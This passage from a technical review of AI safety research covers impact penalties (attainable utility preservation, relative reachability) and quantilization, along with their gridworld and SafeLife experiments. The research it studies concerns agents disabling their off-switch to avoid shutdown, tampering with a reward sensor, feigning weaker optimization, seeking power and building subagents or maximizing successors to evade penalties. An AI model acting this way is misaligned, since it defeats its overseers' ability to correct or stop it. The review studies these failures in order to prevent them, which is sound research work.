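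The result depends on what the agent expects. If it assigns shutdown a probability of only 0.1%, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002, which a useful enough task could outweigh. Turner's agent has no reason to disable the switch while shutdown seems that unlikely. Once it sees the human reach for the switch, the expected outcome of doing nothing changes and the penalty becomes prohibitive. An agent that planned further ahead might disable the switch while the penalty was still small.

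Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses does. Many useful actions, such as a robot clearing a blocked corridor, make other goals easier to achieve.

### A penalty of 1 or of 250

The formula in *Conservative Agency* looks only one step ahead, and this defeats its purpose in the case of the off-switch. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step at which the agent is on, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect

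1 / (1 − γ) = 250

If the agent waits for one step, the best policy for the auxiliary reward is to disable the switch on the next. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ / (1 − γ) = 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If they compared disabling the switch with being shut down, which has a value of 0, the penalty would be 250. With their usual λ of 0.67, the one-step penalty lowers the agent's reward by less than 0.003 after scaling, which is trivial compared with a goal worth 1. The figure of 249 assumes that the agent earns nothing while it waits. If that step counts too, as the definition of the reward suggests, the penalty is zero.

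The problem arises because "doing nothing" here means doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. Comparing inaction rollouts fixes this, as with the vase dropped from a high-rise. In one rollout, the agent disables the switch and then waits until step 9. In the other, it waits throughout and has been shut off by step 9, so the attainable utilities at that point differ greatly.

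### The gridworld study

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small environments. Options repeats the box test from the reachability experiments, and Offset repeats the vase test. In Damage, the agent should not bump into a pacing person. Correction contains the off-switch, which ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. In Interference, the agent should not stop a pallet moving toward a person. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. Only Correction was new. The other environments came from earlier work, including Krakovna's.

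The researchers generated each auxiliary reward by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for every state of the environment, so the rewards carried no information about boxes, people or vases. They used 30 rewards by default, but five were enough. This is surprising, because one might expect to need an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't break things".

Random goals might work because a large loss of options is likely to lower the best reward attainable under nearly any goal. Suppose an agent can reach and remain in any of 99 states, each with a random reward. The best state is worth 0.99 per step on average. If an irreversible action leaves only 9 states, the best is worth 0.90. But if the agent had a million states and lost half, the best would drop by only about one part in a million. Purely random rewards should therefore become less sensitive to such losses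 as the world gets larger, unless nearby states matter much more than distant ones.

The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. Model-free AUP uses the one-step comparison and no model, while the other versions of AUP use rollouts. Relative reachability appears in its original form, which uses an inaction baseline and penalizes only decreases. A "yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

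| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

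AUP does better than relative reachability in the first two rows, which Turner and colleagues attribute to AUP's stepwise baseline and its penalty on absolute changes. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with these design choices. The rest of the table supports them. AUP fails Offset when it uses the inaction baseline and fails Correction when it counts only decreases, just as relative reachability does. The study is therefore good evidence about baselines and the value of penalizing gains, but it provides little evidence on whether attainable utility is a better concept than reachability.

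### Two results for the same off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch test with their own code and partly confirmed this. With the inaction baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty counted only decreases, but not if it counted all changes. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, and this one was not deterministic.

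The two groups report opposite results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna's experiments, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, "probably because this is an irreversible action". In Turner's, the AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the problem of delayed effects. At the start, the agent could still disable the switch, so its attainable utilities were already high, and disabling it changed them very little.

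Neither paper explains the disagreement, but the weight of the penalty may account for much of it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, whereas Turner's comparison used 0.67. Disabling the switch permanently rules out some states, so it should carry a small penalty in both versions, but that penalty might deter the agent only at a weight above 0.67. The results also depend on how the simulation represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues warn that their pattern of results does not hold in a similar environment where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. These tests are therefore weak evidence that any particular penalty makes agents accept shutdown.

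### SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread unpredictably, and an agent can cause one just by walking up to a pattern. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that both AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

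Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earned reward for creating gray cells in marked places, and in the fourth for removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far cells would have to move to turn the green cells' arrangement at the end of an episode into the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing a single pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

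A random reward for each of billions of states would have been far too hard to learn, so the researchers derived a single auxiliary reward from images of the agent's surroundings. The agent first collected these images by moving at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to reduce each image to one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-function for that reward. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. On the hardest of the static tasks, every method got an extra million steps.

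| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy | Somewhat higher | 28% |
| Create gray cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells, random yellow cells appear | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are substantial reductions for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks, because little in them changed unless the agent changed it. But agents trained with the cruder penalty always earned less reward than those trained with AUP, and they usually earned none where yellow cells kept appearing. AUP penalized the agent only slightly for pushing crates, as long as it could put them back.

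Turner and colleagues proved a bound that explains this tolerance. Suppose that the agent can certainly get from one state to another in k₁ steps and back in k₂, and that k is the larger of the two. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the states then differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

These experiments use a γ of 0.97, so the difference is at most 1 for a change that takes one step to undo and at most about 8.7 for one that takes ten. For an irreversible change, it can approach 33.

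The results were less stable than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the easy task with other randomly generated levels, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward, but its side effects were just over half of PPO's, up from 28% before. When they tested the agents on their training levels, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although AUP still did better than PPO when every episode took place in a new level.

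Nobody fully understood why the method worked. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one reward worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Turner and colleagues suspected that attainable utilities for different goals are strongly correlated, so that destroying a pattern lowers most of them at once. If so, any goal should work, but when they replaced the autoencoder with a random function of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells and hardly at all in the task with red ones. The structure of the auxiliary reward evidently matters, even if its content is arbitrary. They also wondered whether the penalty helped the agent learn the task, which might explain why reward sometimes went up.

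The SafeLife experiments did not test the off-switch, and their agents used the one-step comparison. The results support AUP as a way to limit physical disturbance near the agent, which is much less than Turner had hoped for in 2018.

### Impact as something that happens to people

While these experiments were under way, Turner returned to the informal idea of impact in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of illustrated essays that ran into 2020. Turner asked why some events seem like a big deal to us, and answered that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want.

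*World State is the Wrong Level of Abstraction for Impact* argues against the view that impact is mainly about how much the world changes. Jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach would be a vast physical change, but it would not matter to us. Losing your keys or failing an important exam changes very few objects but can matter a great deal. In another of its examples, you receive a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. The bonus would presumably feel just as important, which suggests that the feeling does not depend on a detailed picture of the world.

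These examples make a good case that physical change is not enough for impact. They give weaker support to Turner's claim that attainable utility is the whole explanation. Someone might think it a great loss if an unknown species died out on an island that nobody will ever visit. Turner could reply that this person wants the species to exist, so its extinction leaves them less able to get what they want. That seems fair, but it stretches "what they want" to cover whatever they think matters, which makes it hard to imagine an example that could count against the theory.

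The definition closely matches the ordinary concept of impact. It explains why a broken vase can be a disaster for its owner but not matter to a stranger, which relative reachability can't do. But applying the definition requires knowing what people want, so it fails Turner's own requirement that an impact measure should not depend on human values. AUP meets that requirement only because its penalty measures something different, which Turner described to AXRP as how much the agent changes its own abilities.

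*Attainable Utility Preservation: Concepts* conjectures that agents whose goals differ from ours tend to cause catastrophes because their best plans involve gaining power at our expense. If this is right, an agent that does not gain power will leave our attainable utilities largely intact, even if it does not know who we are. Turner kept this idea separate from any formula. He described one gap between what people want and the concept, and another between the concept and its execution. He thought that AUP had not fully bridged the second gap.

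AUP uses changes in the agent's own abilities as a substitute for effects on people, which could make the penalty too small or too large. Some losses to people barely change what the agent can do. Turner and Ratzlaff (2020), in *Attainable Utility Preservation: Empirical Results*, expect AUP to do well when a robot handles nearby objects, but they acknowledge that effects on the other side of the world need not change its auxiliary values. The penalty may also fail to reflect how much a loss matters. With random auxiliary rewards, crushing a person's only pair of glasses might incur about the same penalty as scratching a wall, since each permanently rules out some states. An agent that charges its battery, meanwhile, becomes better able to do many things and may incur a penalty although nobody is affected.

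A capable agent might also exploit the difference between measured ability and real power. In *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (2020), Turner supposes that the auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and holds it back whenever it pursues that reward. Its measured ability would stay the same while it gained as much power as it liked for its real goal. Turner's remedy was to drop the auxiliary rewards and penalize the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own task. Since he was now concerned with power, he also stopped penalizing decreases. With V for the attainable utility of the task reward, the penalty became

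λ × max( E[V after a] − E[V after no-op], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, no-op) )

In the off-switch gridworld, a model-free agent with this penalty left the switch alone for any λ above 0.125, while the earlier model-free version needed a λ above 1. The new formula also had loopholes, including one that involved building a second agent. It also no longer protects the vase, whatever the value of λ. When the robot goes straight from the door and smashes the vase, it has finished its task and has no more reward to gain, so its attainable utility falls and the penalty is zero.

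## Tests of quantilization and the choice of base distribution, 2017 to 2023

Taylor's guarantee assumes that a proxy utility can leave out harms but never benefits. Later work showed that quantilization depends heavily on this assumption and on whether anyone can supply a base distribution D worth staying close to.

### Hidden benefits and hidden harms

Carey examined the assumption in 2019 with a setting called the robust reward problem. The true performance of an action a is

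U*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

The agent knows the proxy U and the base distribution D but not the hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative. It can assume only that people's ordinary behaviour is adequate, meaning that E_D[I] ≥ −k for some small k. This assumes that a good teacher who forgets to mention something will still show it in practice. The agent should then choose the strategy with the highest expected performance under the least favourable I.

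In the earlier example of a request for a pink car, with k = 0.001, the guarantees depend on which hidden rewards are possible.

| Possible hidden reward | Imitating D | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefits, unlimited harm | 0.838 | 0.980 | −9.0 |
| Unlimited benefits, harm of at most 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Unlimited benefits, harm of at most 1 | 0.838 | −0.010 | about 0 |
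| Unlimited benefits and harm | 0.838 | None | None |

Taylor had covered the case with no hidden benefits. Carey allowed each action a hidden benefit of up to c and proved that

E_Q[U*] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Some quantilizer still has the best guarantee here, if imitation counts as a quantilizer with q = 1. The last term appears because ordinary actions may do some good that the proxy omits, which can make the average under D look fine even though a few rare actions are terrible. In the car example, setting c to 0.01 lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee from 0.980 to 0.890. Once c exceeds about 0.016, imitation has the better guarantee.

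Quantilizing loses its advantage when harm is bounded but benefits are not. Carey proved that no strategy can then guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating. A maximizer can lose no more than the bound, and a quantilizer risks the same loss for a lower proxy score. A quantilizer also gives up ordinary actions that may do hidden good. Suppose people who paint with a brush notice rust and treat it. The 0.1-quantilizer never uses a brush, so it loses this benefit, which may be what made D adequate on average.

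If hidden harm and hidden good are both unlimited, only imitating D has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action, say the body shop, more often than D does, and another, say the brush, less often. If the body shop does enormous hidden harm and the brush does enormous hidden good, the two can cancel out under D. The other strategy gets more of the harm and less of the good, and the difference can be arbitrarily large.

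Actions with large long-run effects fit this last case, because if a small act today can make the distant future vastly better or worse, hidden reward has no useful upper or lower bound. Carey's theorem confirms the most severe form of Taylor's worry about such actions, since even a slight departure from D removes the guarantee.

Taylor's assumption suits contained tasks better. A modest improvement over human performance must be enough, and the designer must be confident that the proxy or the demonstrations include everything important. People also must not be providing some large, unnoticed benefit that the agent would provide less often. Painting a car might qualify, but running a company probably would not, because much of the value of good management never appears in a stated objective.

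### Three games with flawed proxies

Carey then tested quantilizers on three games. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward without falling over, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. The true score is the game's score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends between those bumpers.

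To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared this network with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with an optimizer, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy alone.

| Game | Demonstrations | Quantilizers against the optimizer | Quantilizers against the imitator |
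|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Better | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Better | Somewhat worse |

Two details of the study are unclear. Carey's method description gives values of q between 0.125 and 0.5, but the results graph shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The Hopper demonstrations came from Carey and a student volunteer, whose separate counts add up to 3,735.

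The optimizers failed as expected. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over. In the human demonstrations of Hopper, though, leaning forward correlated with doing well. The proxy was therefore a good guide within D but a bad one outside it, which is the situation quantilizers are meant for. The 0.01-quantilizer did much better than the imitator in Hopper.

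Theory had favoured Video Pinball, the only game in which hidden reward had an upper limit, because the penalty for trapping the ball could lower the true score but never raise it. Yet the quantilizers there did slightly worse than the imitator, and lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy score. Carey wrote in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but while it outperformed the optimizers, it beat the imitator only in Hopper.

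This result is consistent with the theorem, which sets a floor for an exact quantilizer but does not guarantee that it will beat imitation in every game. Carey pointed out that the agents had only samples from D and only approximated the top fraction. There may have been too few samples. At q = 0.01, the network for Video Pinball had about four games to learn from, compared with about 38 demonstrations for Hopper. Discarding most of its examples makes a quantilizer's behaviour safer, but it may then fail to learn a hard game.

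### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had earlier tested quantilizers without human demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, they considered agents that observe a false reward in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

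If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well. For every world in which the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is true, there is another in which the reverse holds, and the robot observes the same rewards in both. Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even then, an agent can end up with almost no true reward, whether it maximizes the observed reward or treats it only as evidence about the true one.

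Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, and stays there. By assumption, at least (1 − t)N states qualify, and at most m of these are corrupt. The average true reward per step is then at least

t × (1 − m / ((1 − t)N))

The best threshold is t = 1 − √(m/N). If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

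The agent uses a fixed threshold, as a satisficer does, but chooses at random among all the states that meet it. Its base distribution is uniform over states, so its safety depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column gives the average expected for an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, from the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and then stays there.

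| Goal tiles | Q-learning | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did far better and came close to an even choice when there were two or four goal tiles. They were further from even with one goal tile, especially at t = 0.8, the theorem's recommended value. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and keep the same two tiles, so the choice of t should not have mattered. The agent in the experiment probably did not choose evenly between those two tiles, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain the difference.

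Their analysis also shows that an agent can randomize over the wrong things. If one action leads to an honest state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks an action at random will end up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks a state at random will end up there half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies has the same weakness, because many of them may collect the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues defined a more general agent that spreads its choice over different sources of reward, but it needs far too much data and computation to be practical.

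### Choices that build on one another

Taylor had left designers to choose between quantilizing each decision separately, which can be dangerous, and quantilizing a whole lifetime of decisions, which achieves little. In two LessWrong posts from 12 April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy worked out an intermediate option for Markov decision processes.

Kosoy assumed that hidden costs belong to states and add up over time. The base distribution becomes a base policy, such as a person's way of doing the job. Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that an agent following policy π spends in state s, and let Z_D(s) be the same share for the base policy. If the base policy's average hidden cost is at most k, the policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximizes

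E[R under Z_π] − k × max over s of Z_π(s) / Z_D(s)

Taylor's guarantee of E_Q[U] − k/q has the same form, with 1/q in place of the largest ratio of time shares. That ratio penalizes the agent for spending much more time in any state than a person would.

If a robot making a thousand separate deliveries always takes a shortcut that people take on 10% of trips, it spends ten times as much time on it as people do. This ratio stays at ten however many deliveries the robot makes, so it can improve every trip without the factors of ten multiplying.

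Now suppose the robot passes ten junctions in a row, and people turn left at each one 10% of the time. A robot that always turned left would end every trip in a room that people reach once in ten billion trips. Kosoy's rule would penalize the robot for the ratio between these two frequencies, so even a tiny k would keep it out of that room. The rule thus allows repeated improvements when the choices are unrelated but limits them when the choices together lead to something unusual.

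The protection works only if the states include a record of whatever builds up. In Taylor's example of trades that spell out a hostile program, the rule discourages the AI from producing the program if each state includes the record of past trades, because such a record is extremely rare under D. If the designers leave the record out, the hidden cost no longer belongs to a state and the guarantee doesn't apply. Kosoy replaced Taylor's unsolved problem of finding a general condition on costs with the more familiar problem of describing the world in enough detail.

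Kosoy also proved that, with ordinary discounting, the best policy can depend on the present state alone, as an optimal policy can, though it generally has to choose at random. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), Kosoy showed that an algorithm can find this policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing once somebody has written down the states, the transitions and the base policy. But if each state includes a record of a million trades, there are at least 2 to the power of a million states, which is too many for even a polynomial-time algorithm to handle. The theorems also assume, as Taylor did, that hidden costs are never negative.

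### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

In November 2021 a contributor to LessWrong with the username itaibn0 called quantilizers a failure, on the grounds that they are equivalent to something AI safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory. The claim is that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can only use plans it can write in

log₂(1/q) bits

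For q = 0.01 this is between 6 and 7 bits, and for q of one in a million it is about 20.

If the best n-bit plan makes up about one in 2ⁿ of all random strategies, a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as that plan. Conversely, suppose a computer uses a fixed formula to generate a long numbered list of random strategies. One of roughly the first 2ⁿ will probably rank in the top 2⁻ⁿ. A maximizer can specify that strategy by its number, which takes about n bits plus a constant for the formula, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer's typical choice.

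This shows that the two agents get similar proxy scores, but not that they are equally safe. The maximizer always names the same strategy, so Taylor's bound does not apply to it.

Readers also objected that the argument assumes D is a distribution over random strategies. Nearly all random motor signals would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small for the robot to make coffee. But if D is based on the behaviour of people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer should do better than they do. It needs only 2 bits of selection because D already includes their skill.

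This reply seems right. A quantilizer's log₂(1/q) bits measure the selection it adds to D, not the intelligence or power of the resulting behaviour. Two bits of selection achieve almost nothing when D is random twitching, but could achieve a great deal when D is the work of expert surgeons or hackers.

### Uniform distributions and the pursuit of power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended Turner's earlier proof that, in many environments, agents with most reward functions do best by staying alive and keeping their options open. It showed similar results for many kinds of agent that don't maximize, including satisficers and quantilizers whose D is uniform over outcomes. A uniform D therefore tends to favor keeping options open, even though it may look neutral.

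For example, a robot chooses between two doors. Behind the left one is a cherry, and behind the right one it can take either an apple or a banana. Its utility function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three fruits in six ways. A maximizer goes right in the four cases where the apple or the banana is worth 10.

A quantilizer with a uniform D over the three fruits also tends to go right. At q = 1/3 it always takes the best fruit, as the maximizer does. At q = 2/3 it picks at random between the best two. Both are on the right in two of the six cases, and in the other four it is equally likely to go either way, so it never favours the left. At q = 1 it ignores utility and goes right two times out of three. Reducing optimization doesn't remove the tendency, because there are more outcomes on the right.

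Turner and Tadepalli attribute power-seeking to retargetability, meaning that a change in the utility function can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If gaining power makes many more outcomes possible, most utility functions will lead a retargetable agent to gain power. On this account, making an agent optimize less hard leaves an important part of the danger in place.

For quantilizers, the result depends heavily on the base distribution D. If D picks a door at random and then a fruit, the cherry has a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. At q = 0.5, the robot favours the left under two of the six utility functions, favours the right under two, and is neutral under the rest. If people choose the cherry 98% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer goes right at most 20% of the time under any of the six. The same contrast appears in the video game Pac-Man. A player who presses buttons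 at random soon dies, but one who picks a final outcome at random and pursues it usually has to survive for a long time first.

The theorem for a uniform D therefore has little bearing on a quantilizer based on cautious human behaviour. It also counts possible utility functions regardless of how likely designers are to write them. It is still a useful warning against assuming that randomness alone provides safety. A designer who has no human data and spreads D evenly over outcomes gives most of the probability to whatever part of the world contains the most possibilities.

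### Deriving the degree of optimization

Even with a good D, the designer has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to turning a knob. Each turn appears to improve performance while raising the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". The designer can use Taylor's guarantee of E_Q[U] − k/q to choose q, but first needs an estimate of k, the proxy's average error.

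Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed to get this information from machine learning. The agent learns a probability distribution over utility functions, for instance from examples of people doing a task well or badly, with human ratings of the results. Its loss is large when it assigns low probability to the true ratings. A generalization bound then limits the average loss on new cases of the same kind. The designers can estimate such a bound by testing the agent on examples held back from training.

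This bound covers only policies drawn from D. If losses are shifted so that none are negative, multiplying the bound by Taylor's factor of 1/q extends it to the policies the agent selects. Gillen's agent considers every utility function consistent with such a bound and chooses the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case expected utility. This calculation determines the degree of optimization, which rises as the agent's knowledge of the goal improves.

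In Gillen's simulations, the result was often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also excluded the policies with the highest estimated utility because those estimates were too noisy. This improves on Taylor's quantilizer, which always keeps the top-ranked action.

A very loose bound would make the agent optimize much less than it safely could. Gillen cited a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when its actual error rate was about 1.8%. He expected the method to limit what agents can do until there are much better ways of teaching them values. The bound also provides almost no information about situations that never occur under D, or about outcomes that people can't evaluate.

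Gillen saw two dangers in the agent itself. Training might produce a system that pretends to optimize less hard than it does. A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximizes. Gillen's best guess for preventing this was to add attainable utility preservation, which would penalize policies that gain much more power than expected. Mild optimization would then need an impact measure to stay mild. Arbital had similarly suggested using each as a backup for the other. One reader replied that forthcoming work by Alex Appel would show that quantilizing agents can be stable.

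Other readers questioned whether the derivation settles as much as it appears to. One pointed out that almost any method of holding an agent back is optimal for some worst-case problem, so designers still have to decide which worst case matters. Another expected that designers would still be tempted to allow a little more optimization, since each small step would seem harmless. Gillen thought deriving q from theory would make people slightly less inclined to adjust it. This may be optimistic, since a company that wanted a more capable agent could also adopt a less cautious bound.

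For planning, Gillen proposed that the agent sample actions one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so that the whole plan follows the right distribution. A reader doubted that many realistic problems can be divided this way without error. Gillen hoped that approximate divisions would be good enough if some samples were rejected to correct the distribution, but had not yet worked on the question.

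### How much of the mildness is in D

Suppose that q stays at 0.25 and only the base distribution D changes. If D describes random motor signals, the coffee robot twitches on the floor. If D describes the actions of human operators, the robot makes good coffee. If D describes engineers who often respond to problems by writing powerful optimizers, the robot may well build one. The value of q therefore controls only how much selection the agent adds to the behaviour that D describes, and doesn't determine whether the agent is mild.

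Quantilization gives an exact definition of staying within a known factor of a trusted source. But the informal goal was to do a task well enough and then stop, and what counts as a sensible, limited way of doing a task is now mostly decided by the choice of the base distribution D. In Gillen's proposal, the choice of q also depends on D, because the bound on the agent's errors is an average over D.

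Moving the problem into the choice of D can still make it easier, because people can record examples of sensible behaviour even though nobody has managed to specify it. Later researchers could use language models trained on human text as a ready-made D. The examples also reflect judgments that nobody thought to state. But people have no examples for situations outside their experience, which is where designers would most like to rely on a formula instead.

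The theorems suggest that designers should often improve D before they lower q. In the earlier example of a cure that people rarely find, making success nearly certain raised the limit on the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100. If better instruments let people succeed once in 100 attempts without becoming more dangerous, a q of 0.01 could make success nearly certain with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

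## Objections to impact measures and attempted repairs, 2019 to 2023

An impact measure needs a baseline, just as a quantilizer needs a base distribution. Most impact measures use inaction as the baseline. This suits a cleaning robot, which can safely stand still, but not a self-driving car on a winding road, which would crash at a bend if it did nothing.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that a baseline should be a safe policy, and that inaction can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving. The stepwise inaction baseline is unsafe at every bend, because it is defined by what would happen if the agent let go of the wheel at that moment. The ordinary inaction baseline is also unsafe if the agent takes over a moving car from a human.

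AUP can even favour the crash. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step at which the car works, γ is 0.9, and one step without steering wrecks the car. The car can then collect a discounted total of 10 if it steers, but only 1 if it does nothing. The penalty for steering is therefore 9 and the scale is 1, so the car loses 9λ by steering and nothing by crashing. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for steering, but it would also remove the penalty for any damage that the default crash would have done. For example, if the car would otherwise have gone through a bus shelter, driving through the shelter on purpose would carry no penalty.

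Inaction rollouts don't help, because they assume the agent stops acting after its present move. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing in the rollout. They suggest rollouts in which the agent keeps following its current policy.

Daniel Filan collected situations of this kind in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (2019). In one, an agent has almost finished building a nuclear power plant, which will soon start up and leak radiation unless the agent adds the safety features. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the leak is now the default outcome, so preventing it counts as impact.

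A designer could replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and staying in lane. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such policies takes time and isn't always feasible, and they consider the problem unsolved. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead wanted the baseline to represent what happens by default, safe or not, so that the agent isn't blamed for outcomes it didn't cause. These purposes conflict for the car, since the default is a crash and the safe policy is not what would happen without the agent. Turner thought the choice of baseline hardly mattered and that even a random action would do, provided it did not systematically help the agent towards its goal. That may be true of an agent that gains power gradually, but for a car at a bend, turning the wheel at random is about as bad as not turning it.

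Choosing a safe default brings human values back in a limited form, because somebody has to judge that braking gently is acceptable and stopping in the fast lane is not. The designer could use recordings of careful drivers instead of writing down everything people value. But the impact measure would then depend on those drivers much as a quantilizer depends on D, and would have the same trouble in situations no careful driver has met.

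The baseline also has to allow good offsetting and prevent bad offsetting. Lindner and colleagues object to Krakovna's solution of rewarding every state in which the task is complete, because a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has an incentive to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent would leave in place while remaining free to undo its other effects. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a single goal.

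In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent plans a stretch of time at once and compares the result with doing nothing from the start of that stretch. It then has a reason to close the door behind it when it leaves, but not to reverse something it did years ago that people may now rely on. This method would still miss harm that appears after the stretch ends, and if the agent were driving a car, the baseline would still include the crash that doing nothing would cause.

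### How an agent could build its way around the penalty

Arbital had described two AIs that each seem to have little impact because the other would do the work anyway. In early 2020, Armstrong showed that a single agent could create a related loophole by building a helper, or subagent. AUP limits what the agent itself can do, but its measurement may not include the helper's abilities.

*Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, describes an agent that earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and once the robot enters one, it can teleport anywhere from then on. This ability represents great power, which the designers want to prevent the robot from gaining, so they use a single auxiliary reward for reaching a red button that is accessible only by teleporting.

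An agent that is k moves from a teleporter has an attainable utility of γᵏ⁺¹ for the red button. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.729 from two moves away and 0.81 from one. The agent starts two moves away. So far, a heavy enough penalty works as intended, keeping the agent at exactly that distance as it zigzags down the corridor past one alcove after another.

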